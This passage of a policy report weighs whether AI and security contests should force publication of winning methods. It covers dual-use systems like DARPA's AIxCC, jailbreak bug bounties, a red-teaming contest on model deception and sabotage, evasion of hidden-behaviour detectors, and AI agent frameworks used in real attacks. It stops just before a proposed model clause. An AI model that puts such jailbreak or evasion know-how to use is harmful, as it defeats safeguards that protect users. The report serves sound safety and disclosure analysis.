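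Several members of Team Atlanta likewise joined the Microsoft group behind MDASH, the company's AI security system, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026). MDASH was open only to a small number of customers at the time. Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, told Microsoft in an interview that part of the attraction was the chance to work with Windows and GitHub. Requiring a team to publish its code doesn't ensure that the people who understand the code will remain available to help with it.

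### Whether maintainers use the tools

As of December 2026, no open-source project's maintainers were publicly known to routinely run any of the seven systems themselves. Private use would be hard to detect, since anyone can download the code. But DARPA, OpenSSF and the teams all had good reason to publicise such a case, and their accounts instead describe the teams sending reports and fixes to maintainers.

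In OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Jeff Diecks said that the maintainers of CUPS, a widely used printing system, were very appreciative of Fuzzing Brain's bug reports, fixes and extra tests. Other maintainers thought it too aggressive for a team to introduce itself by submitting AI-written code. The group advised opening with a report that explains the problem and attaching the fix for consideration.

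Maintainers have reason to be cautious. Diecks (2026) cites a manual review of 630 AI-generated repairs which found that 20–40% were wrong even though they had passed every automatic check. A maintainer who installs a CRS therefore has to check its output, and many volunteers have no time for that. They may prefer that someone else run the system, check the results and send a short report. In that case, the number of maintainers who run the software understates how much maintainers benefit from it, but less of that benefit is due to the release condition.

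Operators of critical infrastructure, whom DARPA particularly wanted to reach, have been slow to adopt the technology. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some didn't see how the systems would fit their equipment, some thought their own security staff were enough, and others were interested but couldn't get permission. Better installation instructions would help only the first group.

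Developers of such systems have reused more of the code. OpenSSF's list of components for OSS-CRS includes some from Trail of Bits, Theori and 42-b3yond-6ug alongside parts of Atlantis. This is reuse in the full sense, and it depends on the rivals' code being public. It is also incomplete, since OpenSSF's *CRS Registry* lists Buttercup's repair component, the one in Chin and colleagues' example, as only planned. *Code-Augur* (2026), a paper on AI vulnerability detection, cites OSS-CRS and one of Team Atlanta's newer components.

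Many of the other components are wrappers around general coding agents such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. By May 2026, users could run the Claude Code wrappers on an ordinary Claude subscription, according to project notes from OpenSSF (2026). As these agents improve, there is less reason to revive a complicated system from 2025. The framework for running and comparing them could well stay in use longer than the seven systems it was meant to rescue.

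OSS-CRS was still active at the end of the year. OpenSSF's *Apply Now* (2026), published on 4 December, advertises places for two trainees, who would each spend 12 weeks building a new CRS for a chosen project or field. Their mentor would be Andrew Chin, the study's lead author, so the project still appears to depend heavily on its founders.

Maintainers can now also get help, including AI-written repairs, without running any of the contest's systems. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) reports that Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies, had processed more than 20,000 findings and written over 2,000 repairs for 500 projects by June. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft used MDASH and reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for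 six projects. These figures count different things, so they can't be compared directly with the 83 flaws from DARPA's scheme.

### What a contest could require

Zhang and colleagues conclude that contest budgets were far above what ordinary users can afford, and that the organisers should have planned for use by open-source projects while designing the contest. DARPA reported that teams spent about $152 per competition task, but a user of a system that needs 20 machines to start must pay for all of them, even to run one task. A future contest could pay winners only if ordinary users can afford to run their systems and open-source projects can use them.

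The rules could require the system to run on a specified computer within a set time limit and model budget. The limits in Chin and colleagues' test would work as a first draft: 32 cores, 128 gigabytes, 24 hours and $50. ARC and AIMO meet this requirement with almost no extra effort because Kaggle scores every entry on fixed hardware. But a tight limit may rule out the most capable designs, and AIxCC's organisers set generous budgets to avoid that. Zhang and colleagues suggest a separate track with limited resources. Another option is to leave the final unchanged and ask winners for a smaller version a few months later, before paying the last instalment of the prize.

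The software, as well as the rules, should limit model spending. Chin and colleagues warn that a CRS without a limit can cost more than $1,000 an hour, which a volunteer might not expect.

Someone with no connection to the team could test a release by installing it from the public files alone and running it on a project that the contest never used. The project should be new because Chin and colleagues found that assumptions from the contest, such as which tools were already installed, often failed elsewhere. To pass, the system should finish its run and produce a report that a person can read. Cybersecurity Dive notes that teams had to rework their output after the contest because they had designed it for a scoring program. The system shouldn't have to find a new flaw, since a sound project may not have one.

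Chin, quoted by Georgia Tech, gave the lack of long-term maintenance and incompatible infrastructure as reasons the systems were hard to use. The published settings for Atlantis specify models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When a provider withdraws a model, someone has to choose a replacement and check that the system still works with it. A contest could hold back part of each prize and pay it out over a year or two while the team maintains the software.

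This condition is the hardest of the three to enforce because students graduate and employees change jobs. The rules could let a team hand the work and the money to a host such as OpenSSF. Maintaining every finalist's system would also be wasteful if a general coding agent soon does the same job, so the organisers could pay to maintain only the systems that have passed the outsider's test and still beat such an agent. DARPA had $570,000 in bonus money left over, which would have paid for a fair amount of maintenance on two or three systems.

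None of these conditions would make the parts interchangeable. To do that, the organisers would have to publish a common interface at the start and probably supply the shared software themselves. They would also need to involve likely users earlier. OpenSSF advised AIxCC's organisers throughout, but to keep the contest fair, it had no contact with the teams until after the final. It then spent months getting to know them. Organisers could avoid this delay by letting maintainers answer teams' questions in public, so that every competitor sees the same answers.

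## Whether mandatory publication is unwise for hazardous methods

If a contest made its winning systems easy for strangers to install, attackers could install them too. That matters little for a program that solves grid puzzles but a good deal for a hazardous method, meaning a technique whose publication would materially help someone cause serious harm. Among the three main contests, only AIxCC set out to produce systems that are plainly dual-use, or useful for both protection and attack, since they would find software flaws for criminals as well as for maintainers.

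### The case against publication

A sponsor that adopts a release condition promises publication before anyone knows what the contest will produce. The AIxCC finalists agreed to publish their systems when they still had a year to work on them, and the systems improved greatly in that year. DARPA reports that teams found 37% of the planted flaws in the semifinal and 86% in the final, and that the share they repaired rose from 25% to 68%. The release clause had no exemption for a system that proved dangerous. DARPA could revise its rules at any time, so it could probably have called off a release in an emergency, but it had set no criteria for what counted as an emergency.

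The prize draws effort toward strong methods, and the scoring identifies the strongest. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One type, the attention hazard, arises when someone points to the most promising of the countless ways to do harm. This shortens an attacker's search, even if all of these methods are already public. A leaderboard can create this hazard, because the sponsor pays to test dozens of approaches fairly and then shows everyone which worked best.

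Bostrom also distinguishes data hazards, which come from specific details such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, from idea hazards, which come from a general idea that a capable reader could act on without the details. A winner's code and weights would be data hazards, and the written account would be an idea hazard. Sometimes capable readers only need to know that something can be done. In a harmless example from the ARC Prize, capable teams rebuilt MindsAI's main technique in about a year without seeing its code. A contest can therefore create an idea hazard just by announcing a score, and withholding the code afterwards only delays the best-equipped imitators.

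A public release also reaches everyone at once. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a method but not to discover it. Who falls in the zone depends on what the researchers publish. Experts who just missed the discovery gain most from the insight, less skilled people gain most from the code, and people who can't afford to train a model gain most from the weights. AIMO's release condition covers all of these, so it would help every group on the same day and give defenders no head start.

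Open-source releases are also irreversible. According to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), the Chinese security company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI, an open-source AI tool for testing networks by attacking them, in late September 2026. It withdrew the tool about two months later because criminals were using it to automate break-ins, even though the project page had told users to test only systems they owned or had permission to test. By then people had made more than 1,300 copies of the project on GitHub, and some independent copies stayed online.

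### Safety contests that could meet the problem

Publishing a winning method could be hazardous more often in AI safety contests than in mathematics contests. A sponsor might pay for attacks on model safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests), for work on hidden behaviour planted in a model, or for systems that reason about dangerous biology. In each field, the risk of publication depends largely on whether a good defence exists and how hard it is to get that defence to everyone who needs it, which Shevlane and Dafoe put near the centre of their framework.

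A company that runs a closed model can strengthen its safeguards on its own servers, and every user gets the change immediately. Nobody can do this for an open model that people have already downloaded, so the same published attack could remain a problem for open models long after companies have protected their closed ones against it.

Defenders want a detector for hidden behaviour, but once one is published, someone who plants such behaviour can keep adjusting it until the detector misses it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar difficulty with Grover, a 2019 model that wrote fake news articles. When Grover's makers removed the articles that their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect, unless the makers retrained the detector on many such articles.

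Mandatory publication looks riskiest in biology. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, so research that helps people make a pathogen may give defenders little to act on. Bostrom noted in 2011 that the genomes of several extremely dangerous pathogens were already public, so most would-be attackers must be held back by a lack of skill and equipment. A good AI system could supply the skill.

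Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse "in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, which nobody can patch. That reason applies less clearly to a contest like AIxCC, whose subject is software. They leave out the ordinary benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so their conclusion does not by itself justify secrecy.

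### The case for publication

Publication gives defenders access to the methods. AIxCC was meant partly for volunteer maintainers and hospital staff, and no organiser could have listed them all in advance, let alone vetted them. If DARPA had kept the systems private, a few agencies and companies would have had them, but most of the people the contest was meant to help would not.

Outsiders can also check what a published system really does. Zhang and colleagues examined the code and results of all seven AIxCC finalists and found that 16% of the repairs from the winning team and 21% of those from the runner-up were wrong. DARPA's announcement had given the number of flaws repaired but no such error rate, which a maintainer would badly want to know. (The organisers also gave the researchers private access to contest data, so public release was only part of what made the study possible.)

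Secrecy can also favour well-funded attackers, because a large intelligence service can build its own flaw-finding system and a volunteer defender can't. Withholding a method may therefore deprive the weakest defenders of help without hindering the strongest attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe partly answer this by arguing that one should count all the likely attackers, not just the most capable. Secrecy slows down less capable groups, and there are many more of them.

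Bostrom's paper is mostly a catalogue of harms, but he argues that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because the benefits of information may be so large that society still invests too little in it. He adds that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He also describes a "norm hazard", the danger that convenient exceptions will wear away a valuable norm. A sponsor that waived release for dangerous methods would create this hazard, because a company that wanted to win the prize and keep its trade secrets would have a reason to call its method dangerous.

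The remaining argument is that others may soon find the method anyway. OpenAI held back the larger versions of its GPT-2 language model in February 2019, fearing people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that two master's students at Brown University then rebuilt and published a version, partly to show that withholding the model was futile.

In computer security the wait now looks short. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. The methods in AIxCC were also less unusual than the prize money might suggest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary fuzzing and a basic repair agent, run reliably, could have placed in the top three. A competent attacker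 could have built much of that from public components.

Shevlane and Dafoe accept only part of this reasoning. They would count the chance that attackers discover a method themselves, but not the chance that another research group will publish it. If every group used that excuse, all of them would publish, so a researcher should ask what decision would be best for the whole field to adopt. Their objection is particularly strong against a contest organiser, because one release condition covers many teams, and the organiser can't justify one release by citing another that it also pays for. The ARChitects, for example, published a close rival to MindsAI's withheld system under the same rule.

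### AIxCC as a dual-use case

DARPA required the release of dual-use systems, but it designed the contest to reward defence. Zhang and colleagues report that a repair earned three to six points, depending on speed, while proof that a flaw existed earned one or two. The proof was an input that made the program crash or misbehave, which is usually well short of a working break-in. Team Atlanta got 171 of its 393 points from repairs and about 80 from proofs. The agency's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge had focused on exploiting flaws in compiled programs. Under the AIxCC rules, teams had to build their systems to find and fix flaws, and needed written clearance for any other purpose.

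These rules influenced what the teams built, but they do not limit what someone can do with a copy. An attacker can run the parts that find flaws and ignore the parts that repair them. The finding parts also worked better, since the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43.

Because the contest used real programs, the systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 on the day of the results. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, in 10 open-source projects, of which the systems had repaired 12. The organisers handled these through coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. Kudu Dynamics, a company that helped run the contest, worked with the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund and Ada Logics to contact each project privately. They sent the maintainers the input that triggered the flaw and advice on fixing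 it. The public received the tools, but the details of each flaw were kept secret until a fix came out or a standard 90 days had passed.

This separation had a weak point, because anyone who got a published system working could have run it on the same projects and perhaps found the same flaws again. The first four systems came out on the day of the results, before most maintainers could have issued fixes. They were so hard for outsiders to run that few people are likely to have managed it before the flaws were fixed, but that difficulty was unintended and also kept defenders from using them. The later work to make Atlantis easier to run helps attackers as well as maintainers.

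In their study's ethics section, Zhang and colleagues raise the dual-use concern that people might adapt the systems' designs to generate attacks automatically, use the study's survey of techniques to speed up work on offensive tools, or exploit contest data about real flaws before repairs reach users. They reply that the systems repair flaws as well as find them, and compare this to Google's OSS-Fuzz, which helps defenders find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. They also kept details of previously unknown flaws out of the paper and its data.

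Withholding those details answers the concern about contest data well. The reply is weaker on attack tools, because it depends on defenders being faster despite having more to do. An attacker may need only one flaw, while a maintainer has to check the proposed repair, release it and wait for users to install it. The systems also offered a repair for only about half of the real flaws they found. Several of the researchers had helped to build the systems, so they were likely to favour publication.

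The usual argument for disclosing software flaws only partly supports DARPA. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that a patch is often ready within weeks, removes the flaw completely, and reaches many users through automatic updates. This is true of a single flaw, but a program that finds flaws can find them faster than volunteers can deal with them, so releasing it is riskier than disclosing any single flaw. Such a program is still much easier to defend against than a new pathogen.

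### Evidence of misuse

By early December 2026, no public report had linked any of the seven AIxCC systems to an attack. When Italian and Swiss agencies warned about automated attacks in November, they named the tools ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI, Cairn, PentAGI and DeepSeek Harness, according to The Hacker News. None of these came from the contest.

This is only mild evidence that nobody has misused the systems. A CRS examines source code on its user's own machines, so a victim would see the resulting break-in but not the program that found the flaw. Investigators sometimes identify a tool only because its operator was careless. In *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*, Zorz (2026) reports that Amazon learned about one campaign after finding a Cairn server that anyone on the internet could open without logging in.

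AI-assisted attacks rose in late 2026. On 24 November, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced the country's first confirmed cases in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* and said that all the attacks it knew of had succeeded. Three days later, *Swiss cyber chief* (Constantin, 2026) reported five attacks, including three on infrastructure operators, two of which succeeded. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google had seen both state-linked and criminal groups adopt frameworks in which several AI agents work together.

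There is no good reason to attribute this rise to AIxCC. The systems had been public for more than a year by then, and better models had become available in the meantime. And the tools that investigators named direct attacks on running networks, whereas a CRS needs a program's source code and the means to build it.

The attacks are still relevant to the wider question because they show how people use AI tools that anyone can download. Cairn's developer describes it as a general problem-solving engine, and it wasn't built specifically for security testing. But Zorz reports that Amazon was the fourth security company in about two months to document its use in attacks. In the campaign Amazon studied, Cairn's agents spent most of a day trying and failing to break into university servers before they found a previously unknown flaw in an open-source medical imaging program. Sponsors of safety contests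 should therefore expect some people to try using a useful release in attacks, whatever its makers intended.

The same episode supports the other side, because the attackers got in through a flaw that the maintainers could have fixed if they had found it first. Constantin quotes the Swiss cyber chief as saying that AI agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw. The purpose of AIxCC was to find and fix flaws early, though its final covered only C and Java programs and the imaging software ran on Python.

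### Comparing benefit and harm

A sponsor can set the two sides against each other in a simple way. Publication is worthwhile on security grounds if

B × D > H × A

where B is the added benefit to defenders per month, D is the number of months they would otherwise have waited for the method, H is the added harm from attackers per month, and A is the number of months the attackers would have waited. Whatever happens after those months would have happened anyway, so it doesn't count. B should also leave out any benefit that the sponsor could have provided by telling a few key defenders privately. Following Shevlane and Dafoe, a sponsor should base A on what attackers could discover for themselves and not on what other researchers might publish.

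If attackers and defenders would otherwise have waited equally long for a method, publication gives it to both earlier by the same amount. The prospect that someone else will soon find the method then makes the decision less important, but it doesn't make publication any better. The prospect of rediscovery favours publication only when attackers would have got the method sooner than defenders.

Two examples with invented figures show that the comparison can go either way. The first is a system that, like those in AIxCC, finds and repairs flaws in open-source software. The second is an attack that defeats the safeguards of many open models.

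| | Flaw-finding and repair system | Attack on open models' safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Added benefit per month (B) | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| Months defenders would have waited (D) | 18 | 12 |
| **Total benefit** | **$36 million** | **$6 million** |
| Added harm per month (H) | $1.5 million | $4 million |
| Months attackers would have waited (A) | 6 | 12 |
| **Total harm** | **$9 million** | **$48 million** |

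Publishing the repair system would do much more good than harm. Skilled attackers could build something similar within six months, while volunteers would have to wait much longer for a version they could afford. But this depends on defenders using the system. If they got less than a quarter of the expected benefit and attackers used it as much as expected, publication would do more harm than good. This is a serious possibility because the AIxCC systems have been so hard to run. Attackers have presumably had much the same trouble, which would also reduce the harm.

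Publishing the attack on safeguards, by contrast, would do more harm than good, because nobody can repair the copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Developers could use the published attack to make their next models safer, but publication adds little because the sponsor could tell the main developers privately. If attackers were only one month from finding the method themselves, the harm would fall to $4 million, and the benefit of publication would slightly exceed it. The harm and benefit would be equal if attackers were six weeks away.

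This kind of calculation works poorly for dangerous biology, because almost all of the expected harm may come from a very unlikely disaster. If publication added a one in 10,000 chance of an epidemic that cost $1 trillion, the expected harm would be $100 million, far more than the benefit in either example. If the chance were one in a million, the expected harm would be $1 million. Nobody can estimate such a probability well enough to tell one in 10,000 from one in a million. Given that uncertainty, it makes sense to wait, because a sponsor can publish a withheld method later but can't withdraw a published one. A release condition with no exception for danger removes the option to wait.

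For AIxCC, the comparison suggests that DARPA was right to require release, though the case for it is not much stronger than the case against. The methods were fairly close to what a capable attacker could assemble, and DARPA could not have reached most of the intended users privately. Release has caused no known harm so far, but its known benefit is modest because the original teams have done most of the bug-finding.

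### Released weights and released code

The risk also depends on whether a team publishes model weights or code that calls someone else's closed model. Anyone who runs an AIxCC system as designed needs an account with a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The company can refuse requests, look for signs of misuse and close the account, and DARPA did not have to design these safeguards.

Weights come with no such check. Someone who has downloaded them can run the model in private and train it further, including to remove its safeguards. ARC and AIMO winners hand over a model that works offline, so if one of their systems were hazardous, its release would be harder to contain. Team Atlanta's fine-tuned Llama, which only helped with repairs, would be of little direct use to an attacker.

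The protection that closed models give may not last. Users can switch most of the AIxCC systems to another model, including an open one. As open models improve, the released code can become more capable without further work by the team that wrote it. A sponsor deciding whether such code is safe to publish should consider the open models likely to exist in a year or two, as well as the closed model the team used.

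## How a contest can pay for a method without forcing its publication

A sponsor can pay for a method and still limit who receives it. Contest designs differ in who sees the method, who decides whether to release it, and what everyone else gets.

| Design | Who sees the method | Who decides on release | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private submission | The organiser | The entrant, or the organiser under a confidentiality agreement | Whatever they choose to publish |
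| Hazard review before release | The organiser and reviewers | The reviewers | Everything, unless the reviewers object |
| Delayed release | The organiser, then everyone | The rules, which set a date | Everything, but later |
| Release to vetted users | Approved applicants | Whoever approves applications | The results of the applicants' work |
| Partial publication | The organiser | The organiser | The defence, the test data or a summary |
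| Coordinated disclosure | Those who can fix the problem, then everyone | The rules, or the people making the fix | An account after a fix or a deadline |

### Private submission

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit unrelated to the ARC Prize, ran the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, or WhestBench, which let entrants keep part of their work private. Each program receives the weights of a randomly generated neural network and must estimate the network's average outputs with a fixed amount of computation. The Center explained in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that predicting behaviour from the weights would help because testers may never hit on the unusual situation in which an advanced AI system would undermine human control.

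The contest offered $120,000 for the most accurate programs and $30,000 for the best ideas, according to *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) by AIcrowd, which hosted the contest. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) let entrants for the ideas prizes email a write-up privately to the organisers or post it on the contest's forum. A public write-up could also win a community prize, typically $500 to $5,000, so entrants gave up little by keeping theirs private.

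To win any prize, a team had to release its code under an OSI-approved licence, and a team that declined forfeited the prize to the next eligible team, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026). Winners could therefore withhold only the explanation of how their code worked. That may still leave a lot undisclosed, because the organisers encouraged entrants to have language models write their programs, and such code can be very hard to decipher.

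Most entrants published nothing during the first phase. *A technique census of Phase 1*, by the contestant jamesrahenry, covers all 53 topics on the forum. One contestant in the census found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions scored better than their own, nearly all without a public explanation. The census concludes that "score prizes reward silence", and the prize money for accuracy was four times the prize money for ideas. A leading team also had much the same reason to keep quiet as MindsAI had in 2024, because the second phase offered another $100,000.

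Contestants who published their methods helped one another. An update to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) covers 14 more write-ups, including one on an entry that was built largely from other teams' published techniques and cut the lowest published error by 29%. But the public learned least about the top of the leaderboard. Two entries with errors far below those of any published method disappeared in a final rescoring, and outsiders still don't know how they scored so well. The new leader hadn't published its method either, though it would have had to release its code to collect a prize.

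The AIMO Interpretability Challenge also collects work privately. Participants upload a program, which the organisers run on their own servers. The schedule gave them from 25 to 30 October 2026 to submit a technical report, and the Fields Model Initiative set aside the first half of November to check the results, the reports and compliance with the rules. As of May 2026, the challenge's instructions did not require participants to publish their programs.

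Bug bounties, or offers to pay for reports of flaws, can be much more secretive. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of questions, here about biological weapons and similar dangers. OpenAI (2025) opened its first in July 2025 and offered $25,000 to the first person to get past the safeguards on ten test questions with one prompt. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) describes another, for GPT-5, that September. By July 2026, OpenAI (2026) had turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. Applicants must pass vetting and sign a non-disclosure agreement. According to *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the agreement covers all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications.

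Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 on similar terms. Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they are in it, but they need the company's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. Anthropic may publish anything they submit. In both bounties, the company receives the method, judges it and decides what to do with it, without promising the public anything. This arrangement is easy to defend while the technique still works, but less so years later.

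### Review before release, with payment either way

None of these contests and bounties lets an independent panel decide whether to publish a method while paying the winner either way. The nearest example is OpenAI's release of the gpt-oss-120b weights in August 2025. Before the release, OpenAI trained versions of the model for misuse in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might, and measured how capable they became. Three independent groups of experts reviewed the procedure, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), and the company adopted many of their recommendations. The model card, a technical document published with the model, lists the ones OpenAI rejected. The experts had only an advisory role, and OpenAI decided whether to release the weights.

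Guaranteed payment would make winners more honest in a contest's review. If a sponsor pays only for published methods, a winner with a dangerous one has a reason to play down the danger. If it pays only for dangerous methods, as these bounties do, a finder has a reason to exaggerate the danger. Paying the same amount whether or not the method is dangerous removes both incentives. The review still needs narrow grounds for withholding a method, so that companies can't use it to protect trade secrets. The sponsor also has to pay reviewers with the time and knowledge to understand the winning entry.

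### Delayed release

Some contests already leave a gap between the award and publication. The organisers of the PUMA challenge, a contest in analysing images of skin cancer tissue, scheduled the winner's announcement for 15 March 2025 and the release of the winning solutions for 15 April. DrivenData, which hosts data-science contests, planned a longer gap for a contest on recognising children's speech. The winning models would first be retrained on broader data, including sensitive recordings, and tested further, and their weights would be released in autumn 2026.

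Neither delay had to do with danger, but DrivenData's plan shows that a contest can schedule work between the prize and the release. If a method is hazardous, a delay helps only if somebody uses it to fix the problem or warn those at risk. Setting the release date in advance doesn't work if the fix isn't ready by then.

OpenAI's 2025 red-teaming contest on Kaggle kept findings private for only three weeks. It invited people to attack gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models, to find its faults. According to Sculley, Marks and Howard (2025), in *Red-Teaming Challenge*, the contest offered ten prizes of $50,000, and a team could submit up to five findings, each stored privately until the deadline. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports over 5,900 participants and more than 600 teams.

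Much of the work then became public. Holistic AI, one of the winners, posted its write-up on Kaggle. Another entrant, 0bserver07 (2025), released *GPT-OSS-20B Red-Teaming Submission* under a CC0 licence, citing the contest's guidelines as the reason. The private period protected contestants from one another, since timestamps settled who had found something first. But it did little for the model's users, because anyone could already have downloaded gpt-oss-20b.

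The scoring made this more awkward because, other things being equal, it gave the most points to the findings that would be most dangerous to publish. Judges gave each finding up to ten points for each of five qualities, including how severe the harm was, how many people it could affect and how reliably others could reproduce it. The competition page describes no step for checking whether a finding would be dangerous to publish.

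OpenAI seems to have managed the risk mainly by choosing which subjects the contest covered. The contest was about faults such as deception, sabotage and hiding abilities during tests, while attacks involving biology belonged in the private bounty that had begun a few weeks before. Any sponsor can do the same with little effort by deciding in advance which subjects are confidential. However, this does not deal with unexpected findings. Someone studying sabotage might find a general technique that also defeats a model's safeguards on biology.

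### Release to vetted users

The Fields Model Initiative uses research proposals to decide who gets AIMO systems and the winners' training reports. Outside contests, Anthropic uses a stricter process. It lets some users work with models without the usual output filters after staff manually check that the organisation is legitimate, follows Anthropic's policies and protects its information properly.

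If the winning system is hazardous, a contest would need to check both an applicant's research proposal and their computer security, because a good proposal is little evidence of good security. Letting researchers use the system on the organiser's machines would also be safer than sending out copies that nobody can recall.

Vetting is a poor way to reach a large, scattered group, such as the volunteer maintainers AIxCC was meant to help, and it fails if anyone leaks the method. It also tends to favour people at well-known institutions, who can more easily prove that they are legitimate.

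### Publishing the defence, the test data or a summary

An organiser can also publish what it learned from an attack without publishing the attack. Anthropic invited people to break a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block harmful questions and answers. The 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours trying to get ten forbidden questions past it. Anthropic published a description of the defence and a summary of the results.

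Anthropic opened a demonstration version of its jailbreak defence to the public for a week in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 researchers took part and four teams earned a total of $55,000 for getting through. Outsiders could learn that the defence was breakable, and roughly how much effort it took to break, without receiving working instructions.

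Releasing test data is a less reliable compromise. OpenAI promised to follow its Kaggle contest with a report and an open data set based on the confirmed findings, so that other developers could test their own models. Such data are useful, but a collection of prompts that make a model misbehave is almost the method itself. Publishing a summary is safer but less useful. According to AIcrowd, it and the Alignment Research Center planned a report that would sort the WhestBench entries by type. Researchers should learn from it which approaches did well, but may not be able to rebuild one.

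The weakness of all these compromises is that outsiders can't test a published defence against an attack they haven't seen, while attackers can practise against the defence.

### Coordinated disclosure

The AIxCC organisers used coordinated disclosure for flaws in real software, and contests also need it for flaws in their own scoring. A WhestBench contestant, mliston, found that the program for counting computation undercounted one operation, which let an entry do roughly twice as much sampling within the compute limit. According to jamesrahenry, mliston disclosed the bug, declared the resulting score invalid and did not select that entry for the final ranking. For the second phase, AIcrowd told entrants in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) to report such errors by private email instead of exploiting them.

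Coordinated disclosure works best when a flaw can be fixed before anyone is exposed to it. In 2025, Anthropic made this possible by offering a bounty for flaws in safeguards it had not yet deployed. But its current terms omit the second half of coordinated disclosure, which is eventually telling the public about the flaw. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models also needs Anthropic's consent to warn the other companies.

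A disclosure deadline, such as the 90 days common in software security, stops whoever is responsible for fixing a flaw from stalling. It is less suitable when nobody can fix the flaw, as with an attack on open weights that people have already downloaded. The organiser would then have to publish a working attack on the due date or let the deadline slip.

### Objections to discretionary review

Every design that withholds something relies on somebody's judgment, which may be wrong. Reviewers may pass a dangerous method because they had a few weeks to study it, while attackers will have years. They may also hold back a harmless one, since people rarely blame a reviewer for caution. Written criteria would at least show their reasoning. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, objected that OpenAI had published no clear criteria for what it treats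 as high capability. OpenAI answered that it used "a holistic process" that considered test results, possible threats and safeguards. That may be a sensible way to decide, but readers can't tell which test result would have stopped the release.

A contest's criteria could include how much skill someone would need to misuse the method, whether a fix exists, and how soon attackers could develop the method themselves. Applying these criteria would still require judgement, but an outsider could see which one had decided the matter.

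Reviewers may also have conflicts of interest. OpenAI's Kaggle contest named seven judges, three of whom worked for OpenAI. The others were Neel Nanda, listed without an employer, and people from Anthropic, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. It helps that the sponsor's staff were a minority, but an employee of a rival company isn't disinterested either. Almost anyone who knows enough to judge a new attack on AI models will have worked with one of the developers. It's more realistic to require panellists to declare their ties, and to exclude current staff and contractors of the sponsor and the entrants, than to look for experts with no connections.

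A sponsor that also makes the model under test might bury embarrassing results. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, asks who decides what counts as evidence in OpenAI's Kaggle contest and whether findings lead to "meaningful changes or merely documentation". The concern is stronger for the confidential bounties, where a finder who thinks the company has ignored a serious flaw has agreed to say nothing. It became public that four teams earned $55,000 for beating Anthropic's classifiers, which is some evidence against the concern, but Anthropic could choose whether to run that test in the open. A default publication date would help more than good intentions, because the sponsor would need someone else's agreement to withhold results.

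Entrants have their own reasons to distrust an organiser's discretion, particularly if the organiser can use it after seeing the results. ARC Prize may issue more or fewer awards than planned "based on the spirit of the prize". In a discussion that Guerrero started on Synapse, a platform for biomedical contests, a participant complained that organisers could collect everyone's write-ups and then delay the scores. The participant wrote that the delay had exceeded a year and a half in some contests, which would give organisers a chance to change the data or even the winners. The participant offered no proof that anyone had done so, but suspicion alone can deter entrants.

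WhestBench limits this problem by basing its score prizes only on a final run with fresh networks. The Center uses its own judgement only for the ideas prizes, which make up a fifth of the total. Contests that review for hazards should likewise let the scoring rules determine who gets paid and have the panel decide only about publication.

Another objection to secrecy is that the public can't check the winning method. A WhestBench write-up, even a private one, must be detailed enough for an independent practitioner to reproduce the main results. The organisers or an outside expert could therefore repeat the work and vouch for it, but the public would still have to trust them. An organiser can also publish a cryptographic hash of the winning files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them. If the files are released later, anyone can use the hash to confirm that they are the ones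 that won. A WhestBench contestant in jamesrahenry's survey noted that AIcrowd published no such hash.

### A model clause

A sponsor could combine these safeguards in a rule like this one:

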